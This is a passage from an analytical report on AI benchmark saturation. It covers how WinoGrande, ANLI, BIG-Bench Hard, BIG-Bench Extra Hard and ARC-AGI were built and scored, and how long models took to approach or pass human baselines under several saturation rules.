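That leaderboard ranked systems by the area under their learning curve, an average of accuracy over five training sets of increasing size, which rewards models that learn from few examples. In March 2021 UNICORN scored 0.866 on this measure and people scored 0.94, according to Wizwand's *AUC on WinoGrande for Commonsense Reasoning*. RoBERTa scored 0.664, so UNICORN had closed 73% of the gap between RoBERTa and people, compared with 82% by plain accuracy. The measure has no obvious meaning for a prompted model, which does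 not train on the puzzles.

Researchers turned to the 1,267 validation questions, which they could score themselves. *WinoWhat* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to the test set's private labels, and adds that developers of new models often don't state which of the two sets they used.

ST-MoE's 96.1% is a validation score, although rankings such as HyperAI's place it directly above UNICORN's test score. The two sets are about equally hard for people, who scored 94.1% on the validation questions. With 1,267 validation questions, the standard error is about half a point, so luck in the choice of questions does not explain ST-MoE's two-point lead over people. But developers normally use validation questions to choose their training settings, which can raise a score slightly. No fine-tuned model is known to have reached 92.5% on the hidden test.

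### WinoWhat: the same puzzles in other words

Gevers and colleagues tested whether models could still solve the validation puzzles after rewording. Five language models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, rewrote every sentence so that the blank came at the end. The researchers picked the best version of each and corrected 433 by hand. They also removed 82 of the original questions, about 6%, for faults such as bad grammar or answers that could be guessed from word association.

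They then tested ten open models from three families, and all ten scored lower on the paraphrases, by 6 to 12 points and about 9 on average. Random guessing scores 50%, so the smaller models lost most of their advantage over chance.

Memorisation was the obvious explanation for the drop. The researchers could search the training data of two further model families, Pythia and Llama 1. They found none of the validation questions in Pythia's data, yet the larger Pythia models still lost 8 to 11 points. They found 22 in a public copy of Llama 1's data, all in academic papers that quoted them as examples. Llama 1 did not do significantly better on those 22 than on the rest (p-values between 0.054 and 0.267 for the four model sizes). With only 22 questions, this comparison could miss a moderate effect, but so few questions could not cause a drop of 10 to 12 points across the whole set.

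As a further check, the researchers labelled and paraphrased 100 hidden test questions and 100 of the original Winograd sentences. Models had probably not seen the hidden questions with their answers, whereas many of the Winograd sentences are in common training data. The table shows accuracy before and after paraphrasing.

| Model | WinoGrande validation | WinoGrande test sample | Winograd sample |
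|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 78% → 70% | 79% → 70% | 88% → 66% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 74% → 68% | 73% → 64% | 86% → 58% |
| OPT 66B | 69% → 58% | 71% → 52% | 82% → 58% |
| Pythia 12B | 63% → 52% | 61% → 60% | 79% → 49% |

The much larger drops on the old Winograd sentences are consistent with models having memorised them. Gevers and colleagues conclude that memorisation plays a minimal part on WinoGrande and that the benchmark overestimates models' reasoning.

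The conclusion about reasoning is less secure, because the scoring method changed along with the wording. For the original puzzles, the researchers inserted each option into the blank and compared the probabilities the model gave to the words after it, which are the same for both options. In the paraphrases nothing follows the blank, so they compared the probabilities of the options themselves, and a rarer or longer option may lose for that reason alone. Also, only 85 of 100 sampled paraphrases were accepted by all three annotators. Gemma 2 27B scored 66% on the original puzzles, while Google had reported 83.7%, which suggests a problem with the set-up. None of the models exceeded 78%, so the experiment cannot show whether GPT-4 or its successors would lose points too.

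### What success proved

Kocijan and colleagues had reached a similar verdict on the whole family of tests three years earlier. They judged the Winograd Schema Challenge easy for people and easy to score, as intended, but not an adequate test of common sense. Its designers had assumed that machines, like people, would need common sense to resolve pronouns. Large models instead used statistical regularities in huge amounts of text. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned the designers in 2011 that engineers would solve the puzzles with clever tricks without making progress on understanding.

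They write that WinoGrande was meant to keep machines from reaching human-level scores until they had common sense, but that it did so only briefly. They cite UNICORN's result, which was still below the human baseline. They also criticise the questions. In one, a waiter cannot cover round tables with square tablecloths because the blank "were square", so the sentence contains its own answer.

Their argument is strongest for fine-tuned models. Training on thousands of WinoGrande questions can teach a model how crowd workers tend to write such puzzles, which may be why ST-MoE agrees with the official answers more often than people do. A prompted model sees a handful of examples at most, so its score depends less on those habits. Kocijan and colleagues acknowledge that one of the main studies they rely on examined only models trained for the task. This gives forecasters another reason to prefer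 the dates for prompted models, even though WinoGrande provides only a minimum.

### Case record

| Entry | Fine-tuned models | Prompted models |
|---|---|---|
| Release | November 2019 (first version July 2019) | same |
| Best score at release | 79.1% (RoBERTa, also the filter model) | none comparable |
| Human baseline | 94.0% (majority of three crowd workers) | same |
| Gap rule (92.5%) | February 2022, 27 months, validation set only | open, at least 52 months |
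| Human-baseline rule | February 2022, 27 months, validation set only | open, at least 52 months |
| Separation rule | too few comparable scores | not met: index about 0.8, but scores well below people |
| Best known score | 96.1% (ST-MoE-32B, validation); 91.3% (UNICORN, hidden test) | 88.5% (Claude 3 Opus, five examples, March 2024) |

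## ANLI: examples people wrote to fool a live model

Crowd workers wrote the items in Adversarial NLI (ANLI), which appeared in October 2019. A live model answered each attempt, and the workers kept trying until it made a mistake. The filters behind HellaSwag and WinoGrande, by contrast, chose among items that already existed.

In natural language inference (NLI), a model reads a passage, called the context, and a statement about it, called the hypothesis. It then labels the hypothesis as definitely correct (entailment), definitely incorrect (contradiction) or neither (neutral). Random guessing gives 33% accuracy. In one ANLI item, the context is a news report about a motorcyclist who left the road and hit a lamppost, and the hypothesis is that the lamppost was stationary. The official label is entailment, because lampposts don't normally move, but the model chose neutral.

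### How a collection round worked

Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, ran the same procedure three times:

1. A writer receives a context and a target label, and writes a hypothesis that fits the label.
2. The model answers at once, and the writer sees the probability it gave to each label. If the model is right, the writer tries again, up to five times in round 1 and ten times in later rounds.
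3. If the model is wrong, the writer explains why, and two other workers check the label. When they disagree, a third decides.
4. The test and validation sets take only errors that the checkers confirmed. The training set also takes items that the model got right.
5. The researchers train a stronger model on the enlarged data and use it as the filter model for the next round.

Writers earned a bonus for every confirmed model error. In rounds 2 and 3, a model chosen at random from a group of RoBERTa models answered each attempt, so that writers could not exploit the quirks of a single model.

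| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter model | BERT-Large | RoBERTa (several copies) | RoBERTa (several copies) |
| Contexts | Wikipedia | Wikipedia | Wikipedia, news, fiction, speech, how-to articles |
| Apparent model errors | 29.68% | 16.59% | 17.47% |
| Confirmed model errors | 18.33% | 8.07% | 8.60% |
| Average attempts per confirmed error | 3.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Test items | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,200 |

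The confirmed error rate fell by more than half after round 1. It rose slightly in round 3 because of the new kinds of text, but on Wikipedia passages alone it fell further, to 6.92%.

The checkers confirmed 62% of the apparent errors in round 1 but only 49% in rounds 2 and 3. In the later rounds, other people did not support the writer's label for about half of the model's apparent mistakes. The procedure therefore depends more on careful checking as the filter model improves.

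### Launch results and the choice of filter model

The older data in this table are mainly SNLI and MNLI, two large NLI sets whose writers were not trying to fool a model. "All data" adds the ANLI training items and FEVER, a set of claims to check against Wikipedia.

| Model and training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SNLI and MNLI only (filter model of round 1) | 0.0% | 28.9% | 28.8% |
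| RoBERTa, SNLI and MNLI only | 47.6% | 25.4% | 22.1% |
| BERT, all data | 57.4% | 48.3% | 43.5% |
| RoBERTa, all data | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% |
| XLNet, all data | 67.6% | 50.7% | 48.3% |

BERT scored zero on round 1 because the test contains only items that this model got wrong. RoBERTa, trained on the same data, got nearly half of them right. On rounds 2 and 3, which people wrote to fool RoBERTa, BERT did slightly better, although RoBERTa is the stronger model on SNLI and MNLI.

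The writers never faced the RoBERTa model in the second row, which had less training data than the RoBERTa copies they did face. It still scored below chance on rounds 2 and 3. The writers had therefore found weaknesses that RoBERTa models share. BERT, which also scored below chance, had many of the same weaknesses.

XLNet, a model from a third family that no writer had faced, gives a rough idea of how much the targeting mattered. It trailed RoBERTa by 6.2 points on round 1 but led by 1.8 and 3.9 points on rounds 2 and 3, a swing of 8 to 10 points. XLNet still got only about half of the items in those two rounds right, so most of the difficulty was not specific to RoBERTa.

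The order of difficulty is the same for recent models. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) tested OLMo 3 32B, an open model released years after ANLI. It scored 74.0% on round 1, 61.1% on round 2 and 56.8% on round 3, after a correction for its preference for certain labels. The score of 0% on round 1 was a poor predictor of later models' performance, but much of the difficulty of rounds 2 and 3 carried over to them.

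### Clues in the hypothesis alone

Nie and colleagues also trained RoBERTa on the hypotheses without their contexts. It scored 49.7%, 46.3% and 42.8% on the three rounds, hardly worse on rounds 2 and 3 than the version that read everything. To compare such results between models, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis use the share of above-chance performance that remains when part of the input is missing:

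R = 100 × (s_partial − c) / (s_full − c)

Here s_full is the score on complete items, s_partial is the score on incomplete ones and c is chance, which is 33.3% for three labels. By this measure, RoBERTa kept 40% of its performance on round 1, 83% on round 2 and 86% on round 3. On the later rounds, most of its gain over guessing came from habits in how people phrase hypotheses, such as using negation in contradictions.

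Nie and colleagues considered whether poor training data could explain this. They trained RoBERTa on ANLI alone, and it scored about 86% on MNLI, as high as a BERT model trained on SNLI and MNLI. They concluded that the data were sound and the test items were too hard for the models of 2019.

Prompted models depend much less on such clues. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis removed the context for six of them, the models kept 15% to 37% of their above-chance performance, averaged over the rounds. The comparison with RoBERTa is loose, because RoBERTa had trained on hypotheses alone and the prompted models had not. The researchers also removed all nouns from the items, and models that answered without reasoning first then kept 14% to 29% of their performance on ANLI and 36% to 72% on MNLI. A high score on ANLI is therefore better evidence of inference than a high score on MNLI.

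Contamination seems to matter little. For rounds 1 and 2, more than 70% of the contexts appear in the public training data of an earlier OLMo model, which is expected because they are Wikipedia passages. But only 1% to 4% of the longer hypotheses appear in that data, and models were no more robust on items whose contexts appear in it.

### Scores from 2019 to 2026

| Date | Model | Conditions | Items | Score |
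|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | XLNet | fine-tuned | round 3 test | 48.3% |
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | prompted, a few examples | round 3 validation | about 40% |
| February 2022 | ST-MoE-32B | fine-tuned | round 3 test | 74.7% |
| April 2024 | GPT-3.5 | prompted, seven examples | rounds not stated | 58.1% |
| 2024 | best of six Llama and Mistral models | prompted, varying examples | round 3 validation | at most 70% |
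| November 2026 | GPT-4o | prompted, no examples | average of three test sets | 71.4% |
| November 2026 | Qwen3.8-27B | prompted, no examples | average of three test sets | 75.2% |
| November 2026 | Grok 4.7 | prompted, with reasoning | average of three test sets, subset | 77.9% |

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the GPT-3 paper, reports that every smaller version of GPT-3 scored almost exactly at chance on ANLI. GPT-3 itself showed clear progress only on round 3, where it scored almost halfway between chance and the best fine-tuned model's score. In *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020) took these results as a sign that ANLI "may require radically new ideas".

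Within two years, *ST-MoE* reported that a very large fine-tuned model scored 74.7% on round 3, 21 points above the previous best fine-tuned score. Fine-tuning a very large model was already a familiar method by then. The best prompted models still scored about 41%.

*Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) tested six models, the largest being Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. None scored above 70% on round 3, even with many solved examples in the prompt. All six were base models, which had only been through general training, so the result is weak evidence about the chat models most people used in 2024.

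The newest scores, from Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, cover eight language models, but none is a current flagship from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. All except Grok 4.7 had to answer with a single word and no reasoning. Under these conditions, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 57.7%, barely more than the 56.1% that the 2019 RoBERTa model scored in the same study, which suggests that the set-up lowers scores. Grok 4.7 could reason first but answered only the first 400 items of each task. The strongest models of late 2026 would probably do better, but they have no known ANLI scores.

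### How disagreement limits the attainable score

ANLI has no independent human baseline. The human baselines for HellaSwag and WinoGrande are majority votes of several workers, but on ANLI that method would give 100%, because an item entered the test only if most of its checkers accepted the label. The closest substitute is the rate at which individual checkers agreed with the writer, which was 86.1%, 84.6% and 83.9% in the three rounds. The same checkers' votes decided which items stayed, so a new group might well score lower.

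In a study by Williams and colleagues, a linguist with ten years' experience spent several hundred hours annotating all 3,200 validation items. The linguist rejected the official label for 3.3% of the items in round 1, 2.5% in round 2 and 2.2% in round 3. About 3% of items had more than one reasonable label. Around 14% had some imperfection, but that includes spelling mistakes and foreign text, which need not change the answer.

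Based on these figures, the highest attainable score would be about 96%, 11 points above a typical checker's. A flawless model would lose the 2.6% of items with wrong labels and, if each ambiguous item had two reasonable labels, half of the 3% that are ambiguous.

The estimate is based on one person's judgement, and some labels that passed the checks are still debatable. In one item, Greg gives a survey all the information he is comfortable sharing, and the hypothesis is that he gave some of it. The writer and both checkers called this a contradiction, because "some" usually suggests "not all". The model answered entailment, which is correct in formal logic.

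Other labels are out of date. One hypothesis gives the age of *Toolbox Murders* as both 41 and 15 years, which was correct in 2019 for the 1978 film and its 2004 remake. The official label is still entailment, although a model using the current year should now choose contradiction.

To measure disagreement properly, researchers need many labels per item. ChaosNLI has 100 labels for each of about 4,500 items, but the items come from SNLI, MNLI and a third set. *A Rose by Any Other Name* (2024) notes that no such distribution of human judgements is available for ANLI. *VariErr NLI* (2024) describes a way to separate real mistakes from reasonable differences by asking annotators to explain their labels, but it also uses items from other sets.

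Evidence from MNLI suggests that disagreement over labels can account for many apparent mistakes. Madaan and colleagues read 40 of Llama 3.1 405B's MNLI answers that had been marked wrong, and every one involved some ambiguity. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found that Grok 4.7 scored 71.8% on MNLI, while a small fine-tuned RoBERTa scored 87.8%. They also made new items in MNLI's style and kept only those whose labels all their volunteers accepted. Grok scored 98.2% on these. The new items may simply be easier, but a fine-tuned model also learns how MNLI's annotators separated neutral from the other labels, which a prompted model has to infer.

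The same problem probably lowers prompted models' scores on ANLI by an unknown amount. It is unlikely to explain the whole shortfall, since even Grok's 77.9% is about seven points below the agreement rate of individual checkers.

### A moving target that stayed in place

Instead of a fixed test, Nie and colleagues proposed a "moving post", with new rounds added whenever models caught up. They pointed out that models took about 15 years to come near human performance on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and about seven to surpass it on ImageNet, a set of photographs. GLUE, a collection of language tests, needed a harder successor soon after BERT appeared.

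The Dynabench platform later adopted the procedure, but researchers kept using the three rounds from 2019. *Pushing the boundary on NLI* (2025) used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, to train models of up to 32 billion parameters to reason about NLI items, including ANLI's. Perez, Gabín and Parapar (2026), in *The ROI of Small Examples*, used round 3 to test whether prompts work better with many short examples or a few long ones. Their best result was Gemma 3 27B's score of 66.8 out of 100 on macro-F1, which weights each label equally.

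A fixed test set lets researchers compare results from different years. When the set changes each round, its difficulty changes too, and a falling score may mean a harder test instead of a worse model. New rounds also take more work. Writers needed nearly twice as many attempts per confirmed error after round 1, and the checkers rejected half of the apparent errors. If a filter model agreed with the checkers as often as people agree with one another, most of its "errors" would be disputed labels.

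### When laboratories stop reporting a test

Madaan and colleagues slightly overstate when they say that GPT-3's was the only major language model release to include an NLI score. Microsoft's *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024) lists ANLI scores between 52.8% and 58.1% for its own models. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), published eight months later, discusses tests of general knowledge, science, mathematics and programming instead.

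ANLI was still informative. Madaan and colleagues found that it clearly separated larger models from smaller ones and that scores rose during training. The five best averages from November 2026 range from 61.6% to 77.9%, which gives a saturation index of about 0.03, far below the 0.7 required for saturation.

This report keeps ANLI in the reference class as an open case. The sets with firm saturation dates are mostly those that models mastered quickly, so leaving out sets like ANLI would make the typical interval look too short.

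Even then, the usual statistical methods assume that measurement stopped for reasons unrelated to how much longer the set would have lasted. If laboratories dropped ANLI because their models did badly on it, it probably had more time left than other sets of the same age. If they dropped it because interest in NLI had faded, the assumption roughly holds. The published record does not establish why they dropped it.

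ANLI's minimum lifespan depends on which models count as frontier models. With individual checkers' agreement as a substitute baseline, the gap rule requires an average of about 82% over the three rounds. GPT-4o, a frontier model when OpenAI released it in May 2024, falls short of that, so ANLI lasted at least 55 months. If Grok 4.7 also counts, the minimum is 85 months.

### Case record

| Entry | Fine-tuned models | Prompted models |
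|---|---|---|
| Release | October 2019 | same |
| Best score at release | 55.7% average of three rounds (RoBERTa, also a filter model); 48.3% on round 3 (XLNet) | none published at launch |
| Human baseline | none; individual checkers agreed with 84% to 86% of labels | same |
| Gap rule (substitute baseline) | open, at least 28 months (round 3, about 80% needed) | open, at least 55 months, or 85 with Grok 4.7 (average, about 82% needed) |
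| Human-baseline rule (substitute baseline) | open, at least 28 months | open, at least 55 months, or 85 with Grok 4.7 |
| Separation rule | too few comparable scores | not met: index about 0.03 |
| Best known score | 74.7% on round 3 (ST-MoE-32B, February 2022) | 77.9% average (Grok 4.7, subset of items, November 2026) |

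## BIG-Bench Hard and its replacement, BIG-Bench Extra Hard

Suzgun, Scales and colleagues introduced BIG-Bench Hard in October 2022 in *Challenging BIG-Bench Tasks and Whether Chain-of-Thought Can Solve Them*. It consists of whole BIG-Bench tasks that language models did badly on, whereas HellaSwag, WinoGrande and ANLI were built by selecting single items. BIG-Bench is a collection of more than 200 language tasks from many research groups.

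Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues (2023), in *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains*, list the criteria. A task had to meet all of these conditions:

- It had at most three subtasks and at least 103 examples.
- BIG-Bench included scores from human raters for it.
- A program could mark the answers, because they were multiple-choice or had to match a text exactly.
- The best reported model did not beat the average human rater.

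Twenty-three tasks met the conditions. *Effectiveness of Chain-of-Thought in Distilling Reasoning Capability from Large Language Models* (2025) counts 27 tasks because some have subtasks, and sorts them into algorithms and arithmetic, language understanding, world knowledge, and multilingual reasoning. LLM Stats' *BIG-Bench Hard* lists 6,511 questions in total.

Only the last condition concerns difficulty, and luck could affect it. Most tasks have about 250 questions, so a model's score on one task has a standard error of about three points. A model as good as the average rater could have scored lower by chance, and the task would then have entered the set.

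### Writing out the reasoning

One of the tasks asks for the value of a Boolean expression, which combines "True" and "False" with the words "and", "or" and "not". Schaeffer and colleagues reprint this item:

not ( ( not not True ) )

The two inner "not"s cancel out, so the part in brackets is True. The outer "not" then makes the whole expression False.

In the BIG-Bench tests used to select the tasks, models had to give the answer directly. Suzgun and colleagues also tried chain-of-thought prompting, in which the prompt contains a few solved examples with the reasoning written out, and the model writes its own reasoning before it answers. They wrote three examples by hand for each task.

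*Reactor Mk.1 performances* (2024) recounts that with this prompt, Codex, an OpenAI model trained heavily on computer code, beat the average rater on 17 of the 23 tasks, and Google's PaLM did so on 10. Suzgun and colleagues reported that Codex's average over all tasks rose from 56.6% to 73.9%, while the average rater scored 67.7%.

PaLM's results on the 10 tasks are the clearest evidence that the prompt caused the improvement, because PaLM was one of the models whose direct answers had fallen short. Codex improved more, but mainly on the algorithmic tasks. Schaeffer and colleagues describe its gains on the language tasks as mediocre, and it did worse than before on some of them.

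They also tested whether the solved examples had to be logical by rewriting the reasoning in each one so that it made no sense but still ended in the right answer. In one altered example, the stated reason for simplifying a double "not" was that English does not permit multiple negatives. Codex's average score with these prompts was about as high as with valid reasoning, and higher than with direct answers.

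Schaeffer and colleagues found errors in the original prompt examples for at least three tasks, and the people who wrote the prompts confirmed the errors. In one arithmetic example, −41 changed to −61 partway through, and the text then gave the product of −61 and −3 as 123. The correct product is 183, although 123 was the right answer to the original question.

Codex's gain therefore did not come mainly from copying correct logic in the examples. It may have come from working in steps at all, or from having examples of what a full answer looks like. The experiment covered only one model, and the researchers wrote only one version of each illogical example.

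This result makes the interval harder to measure, because Suzgun and colleagues published the set and a way to pass much of it in the same paper. On most of the 23 tasks, an existing model needed only a different prompt to beat the average rater. A forecaster who read only that no model had done so might have expected the failures to last until better models arrived. A reported failure depends on both the model and the test method, so nobody can estimate how long it will last without knowing which other methods the testers tried.

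### Scores above 90%

The first known score above 90% came in June 2024, 20 months after the benchmark's release, when Anthropic announced 93.1% for the first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Codesota's *BIG-Bench Hard*, a public ranking, lists the same score for the October 2024 version. This fits the LLM Stats ranking, where two Anthropic models with the same price and input limit share first place.

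Developers then largely stopped reporting scores on the set, as Kazemi and colleagues noted. LLM Stats' main ranking for it has only 21 models, compared with 214 for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Some developers continued for longer, and *BBH*, a separate LLM Stats ranking of 11 models, has Alibaba's Qwen3 235B, a 2025 model, in first place with 88.9%. Researchers who train smaller models still use the set.

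### Guessing and shortcuts

Before building BIG-Bench Extra Hard, Kazemi and colleagues examined BIG-Bench Hard and found that some of its tasks were easier than they looked. Eight of the 23 tasks have only two possible answers, so guessing gives 50% on each. A model that guesses on every task gets about 17 points of its overall average from those eight.

Guessing also makes high scores look better than they are. If a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions in a two-answer task and guesses the rest, its expected accuracy a is

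a = k + (1 − k)/2, so k = 2a − 1

A score of 90% then means that the model knew about 80% of the answers.

Other tasks allowed shortcuts. In one, the model reads a list of drawing commands and names the resulting shape. The command "L" draws a straight line, and three "L" commands always meant a triangle, so a model could identify a triangle by counting letters, without working out where the lines went.

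Both defects tend to make a test set saturate sooner. However, they do not explain the effect of written reasoning, because Codex could have guessed or used shortcuts with either prompt. It is also unclear how much of the 93.1% came from shortcuts. To find out, researchers would have to change the drawings so that the number of commands no longer revealed the shape, and retest the same models.

### How the harder set came about

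BIG-Bench Extra Hard, released in February 2025, replaces each of BIG-Bench Hard's 23 tasks with a new one that requires a similar kind of reasoning. In the new Boolean task, for example, the model must pick the one true expression from five long ones, so guessing scores 20% instead of the original task's 50%. The expressions include arithmetic and factual statements, such as one naming a country's capital.

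Kazemi and colleagues made each task harder until both of their reference models scored below 70%. Both were Google Gemini models, one for general use and one trained to reason at length before answering.

This procedure dealt with the weakness that chain-of-thought prompting had exposed in the older set. A task that became easy once a model wrote out its reasoning would not have passed the check with the reasoning model. But both reference models came from one company, so a model from another developer might have found the tasks easier. At launch, the highest score did belong to an outside model, OpenAI's o3-mini, although it was still far from perfect:

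| Best model of each type at launch | Harmonic average | Ordinary average |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose (Gemini 2.0 Flash) | 9.8% | 23.9% |
| Reasoning (o3-mini, high setting) | 44.8% | 54.2% |

The ordinary average, also called the micro average, is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. The harmonic average combines the scores on the tasks, a₁ to a₂₃, in a way that gives low scores much more weight:

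H = 23 / (1/a₁ + 1/a₂ + … + 1/a₂₃)

One very weak task can sharply lower a model's harmonic mean. A model that scores 60% on 22 tasks and 1% on the 23rd has a simple mean of 57.4% but a harmonic mean of 16.8%. Testers adjust the formula slightly because a score of zero would otherwise require dividing by zero.

Gemini 2.0 Flash's harmonic average was less than half its ordinary average, so it must have done very badly on some tasks. Kazemi and colleagues recommend the harmonic average for the full set of 4,520 questions and the ordinary average for a smaller version. The harmonic average suits a developer who needs a model without serious weaknesses. It is an awkward way to measure how long a test set lasts before saturation, because one hard task can keep it low long after models have mastered the others.

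### Where the 74.4% comes from

Gemma 4 31B, a Google model that anyone can download, has the highest published score on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, at 74.4%. LLM Stats ranks it first of nine models, all with developer-reported scores. The same page lists the best results at launch as 9.8% to 44.8%, which suggests a rise of almost 30 points from the top of that range.

That comparison mixes the two averages. Google's model card gives the 74.4% without naming the type of average, but Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (July 2026) labels it a micro average. It should therefore be compared with the launch score of 54.2%, which makes the rise 20 points. The label does not show whether Google used the full set or the smaller version.

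The report gives these results for the Gemma family:

| Model | Ordinary average |
|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 74.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 64.8% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 53.0% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 33.1% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 21.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 19.3% |

Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B are similar in size, but their scores differ by 55 points. The Gemma 4 models could reason before answering, while Google DeepMind's model card lists Gemma 3 as tested without that step. Written reasoning may therefore account for some of the difference, as it did for Codex in 2022, but the results do not separate its effect from that of Gemma 4's newer training.

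Contamination is unlikely to explain much of the score, because Google DeepMind gives January 2025 as the cutoff for Gemma 4's pretraining data, one month before the set became public. But the cutoff does not cover later stages of training, which could have included similar puzzles.

Gemma 4 31B is also not a frontier model. On 19 June 2026 it ranked 43rd on Arena, a site where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 ranked first. The strongest models of late 2026 would very probably score well above 74.4% on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, but they have no known results on it.

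*Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (September 2026), which uses the set, describes the scores of even the strongest reasoning models as modest. That was fair for the launch results, but it is hard to reconcile with 74.4% for a model of Gemma's size, even allowing for the paper's use of the stricter harmonic average.

### Why researchers disagree about saturation

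Kazemi and colleagues built BIG-Bench Extra Hard because they considered BIG-Bench Hard saturated. But Akhtar and colleagues write that BIG-Bench Hard and ARC-AGI "remain unsaturated despite prolonged exposure". Both judgments make sense under the criteria each group used for saturation.

Kazemi and colleagues noted that the best models scored above 90% overall and nearly perfectly on many tasks, which left little room for improvement. If saturation means a score of 90%, BIG-Bench Hard lasted 20 months.

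The human-baseline rule gives an even earlier date if the baseline is the average rater's score of 67.7%. Codex scored 73.9% in the paper that introduced the set, so the interval is zero. However, the average rater's score is an easier baseline to beat than the majority votes for HellaSwag and WinoGrande. Suzgun and colleagues also reported the best rater's score on each task, and those scores average 94.4%. This baseline is closer in difficulty to a majority vote, though different people may have set the best scores on different tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell 1.3 points short of that average.

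Under the gap rule, the best-rater baseline gives a threshold of 90.6% starting from Codex's direct answers and 92.4% starting from its answers with written reasoning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed both in June 2024, so the interval is 20 months whichever Codex score counts as the best at release. This interval is the fairest one to compare with the other cases.

Akhtar and colleagues instead ask whether the top five models can still be distinguished. BIG-Bench Hard has 6,511 questions, which gives it an effective size of about 80.7 in their saturation index. If the best score is 93.1%, the fifth-best must be at least about 90.5% for the index to reach 0.7. With Qwen3's 88.9% in fifth place, the index would be 0.42, so BIG-Bench Hard would be unsaturated by this measure.

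But the index depends on published scores, and few newer models have one. The top five therefore still includes older and smaller models, whose scores are further apart than those of today's leaders would probably be. If five current models scored between 93% and 95%, the index would be at least 0.75. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that many leaderboards omit new models. Saturation may be why BIG-Bench Hard's leaderboard omits them.

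Kazemi and colleagues' verdict is the more useful one for a forecaster interested in frontier models. The low index is not an error, because the set can still rank weaker models, but it is poor evidence that the tasks still challenge the best ones. The verdict also weakens one of the examples Akhtar and colleagues use to argue that expert-curated sets last longer.

BIG-Bench Extra Hard is open under the separation rule. The four highest known ordinary averages are 74.4%, 64.8%, 54.2% and 53.0%. Even if the fifth were also 53.0%, the index for the full set would be about 0.001. The other two rules give no date because no human baseline has been published.

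### Case records

| Entry | BIG-Bench Hard | BIG-Bench Extra Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Release | October 2022 | February 2025 |
| Best score at release | 56.6% with direct answers, 73.9% with written reasoning (Codex) | 54.2% ordinary, 44.8% harmonic (o3-mini) |
| Human baseline | 67.7% (average rater); 94.4% (best rater on each task) | none published |
| Gap rule | at release (average rater); June 2024, 20 months (best rater) | no date possible |
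| Human-baseline rule | at release (average rater); 1.3 points short in 2024 (best rater) | no date possible |
| Flat 90% threshold | June 2024, 20 months | open; no frontier scores known since launch |
| Separation rule | not met: index about 0.4 or lower, from incomplete scores | not met: index about 0.001 or lower on the full set |
| Test conditions | prompted, usually three examples with written reasoning | prompted; the leading models reason before answering |
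| Best known score | 93.1% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2024) | 74.4% ordinary (Gemma 4 31B, 2026) |

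## ARC-AGI: three generations of puzzles easy for people

François Chollet designed the 2019 version of ARC-AGI without using a model to filter the tasks. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he later co-founded with Mike Knoop, released successors in 2025 and 2026. For both, it kept only tasks that at least two ordinary testers had solved.

A low score at launch is therefore not a by-product of filtering, unlike BERT's 0% on the first round of ANLI, and a new model gains little just from having different weaknesses. But the tasks all require much the same ability, so a model that acquires it may solve most of them at once. Scores on ARC-AGI have tended to stay near zero for a long time and then rise very quickly.

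### A grid puzzle and a game

The first two versions consist of puzzles on coloured grids. The solver usually sees two to five pairs of grids, works out the unstated rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. In ARC-AGI-1, a single rule is often enough, such as "objects fall down". Puzzles in ARC-AGI-2 combine several rules. In *ARC-AGI-2*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) describe a puzzle in which the solver must crop the grid to a framed rectangle, resize the coloured objects and fit each one into the hole of the same shape.

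ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small video games. At each turn the player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and presses a key or clicks on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. In the game cd82, one key turns a container and another dips it in paint, and the player has to copy a pattern shown in the top left corner. Eight of the eleven people who tried this game finished every level.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes how models failed at such games in spring 2026. In cd82, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had noted what both keys did by its sixth move, but it never combined their effects into a plan, and it scored 0%. In another game, it passed the first level acting on the false assumption that a click teleported its character, then got stuck on the second, where the player has to match shapes and push them.

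### ARC-AGI-1: four flat years, then o3

Language models made almost no progress on ARC-AGI-1 until late 2024. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports scores of 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 and 5% for GPT-4o in 2024, although Chollet and colleagues estimate that developers scaled up their base models more than 10,000-fold between 2020 and early 2024. Specialised programs did better. The winner of a 2020 contest scored 20% by searching through combinations of hand-written operations, and the record was about 34% in early 2024.

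On 20 December 2024, ARC Prize published results for a preview of o3, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. The preview scored 75.7% with six samples per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024. The larger run cost about $4,560 per puzzle, compared with about $5 to pay a person.

The rise from 5% to 87.5% took about seven months from GPT-4o's release. At the earlier rate of five points in four years, it would have taken 66 years. Chollet attributed the jump to a new method, reasoning at test time, and wrote that giving GPT-4 more computing power would not have produced it.

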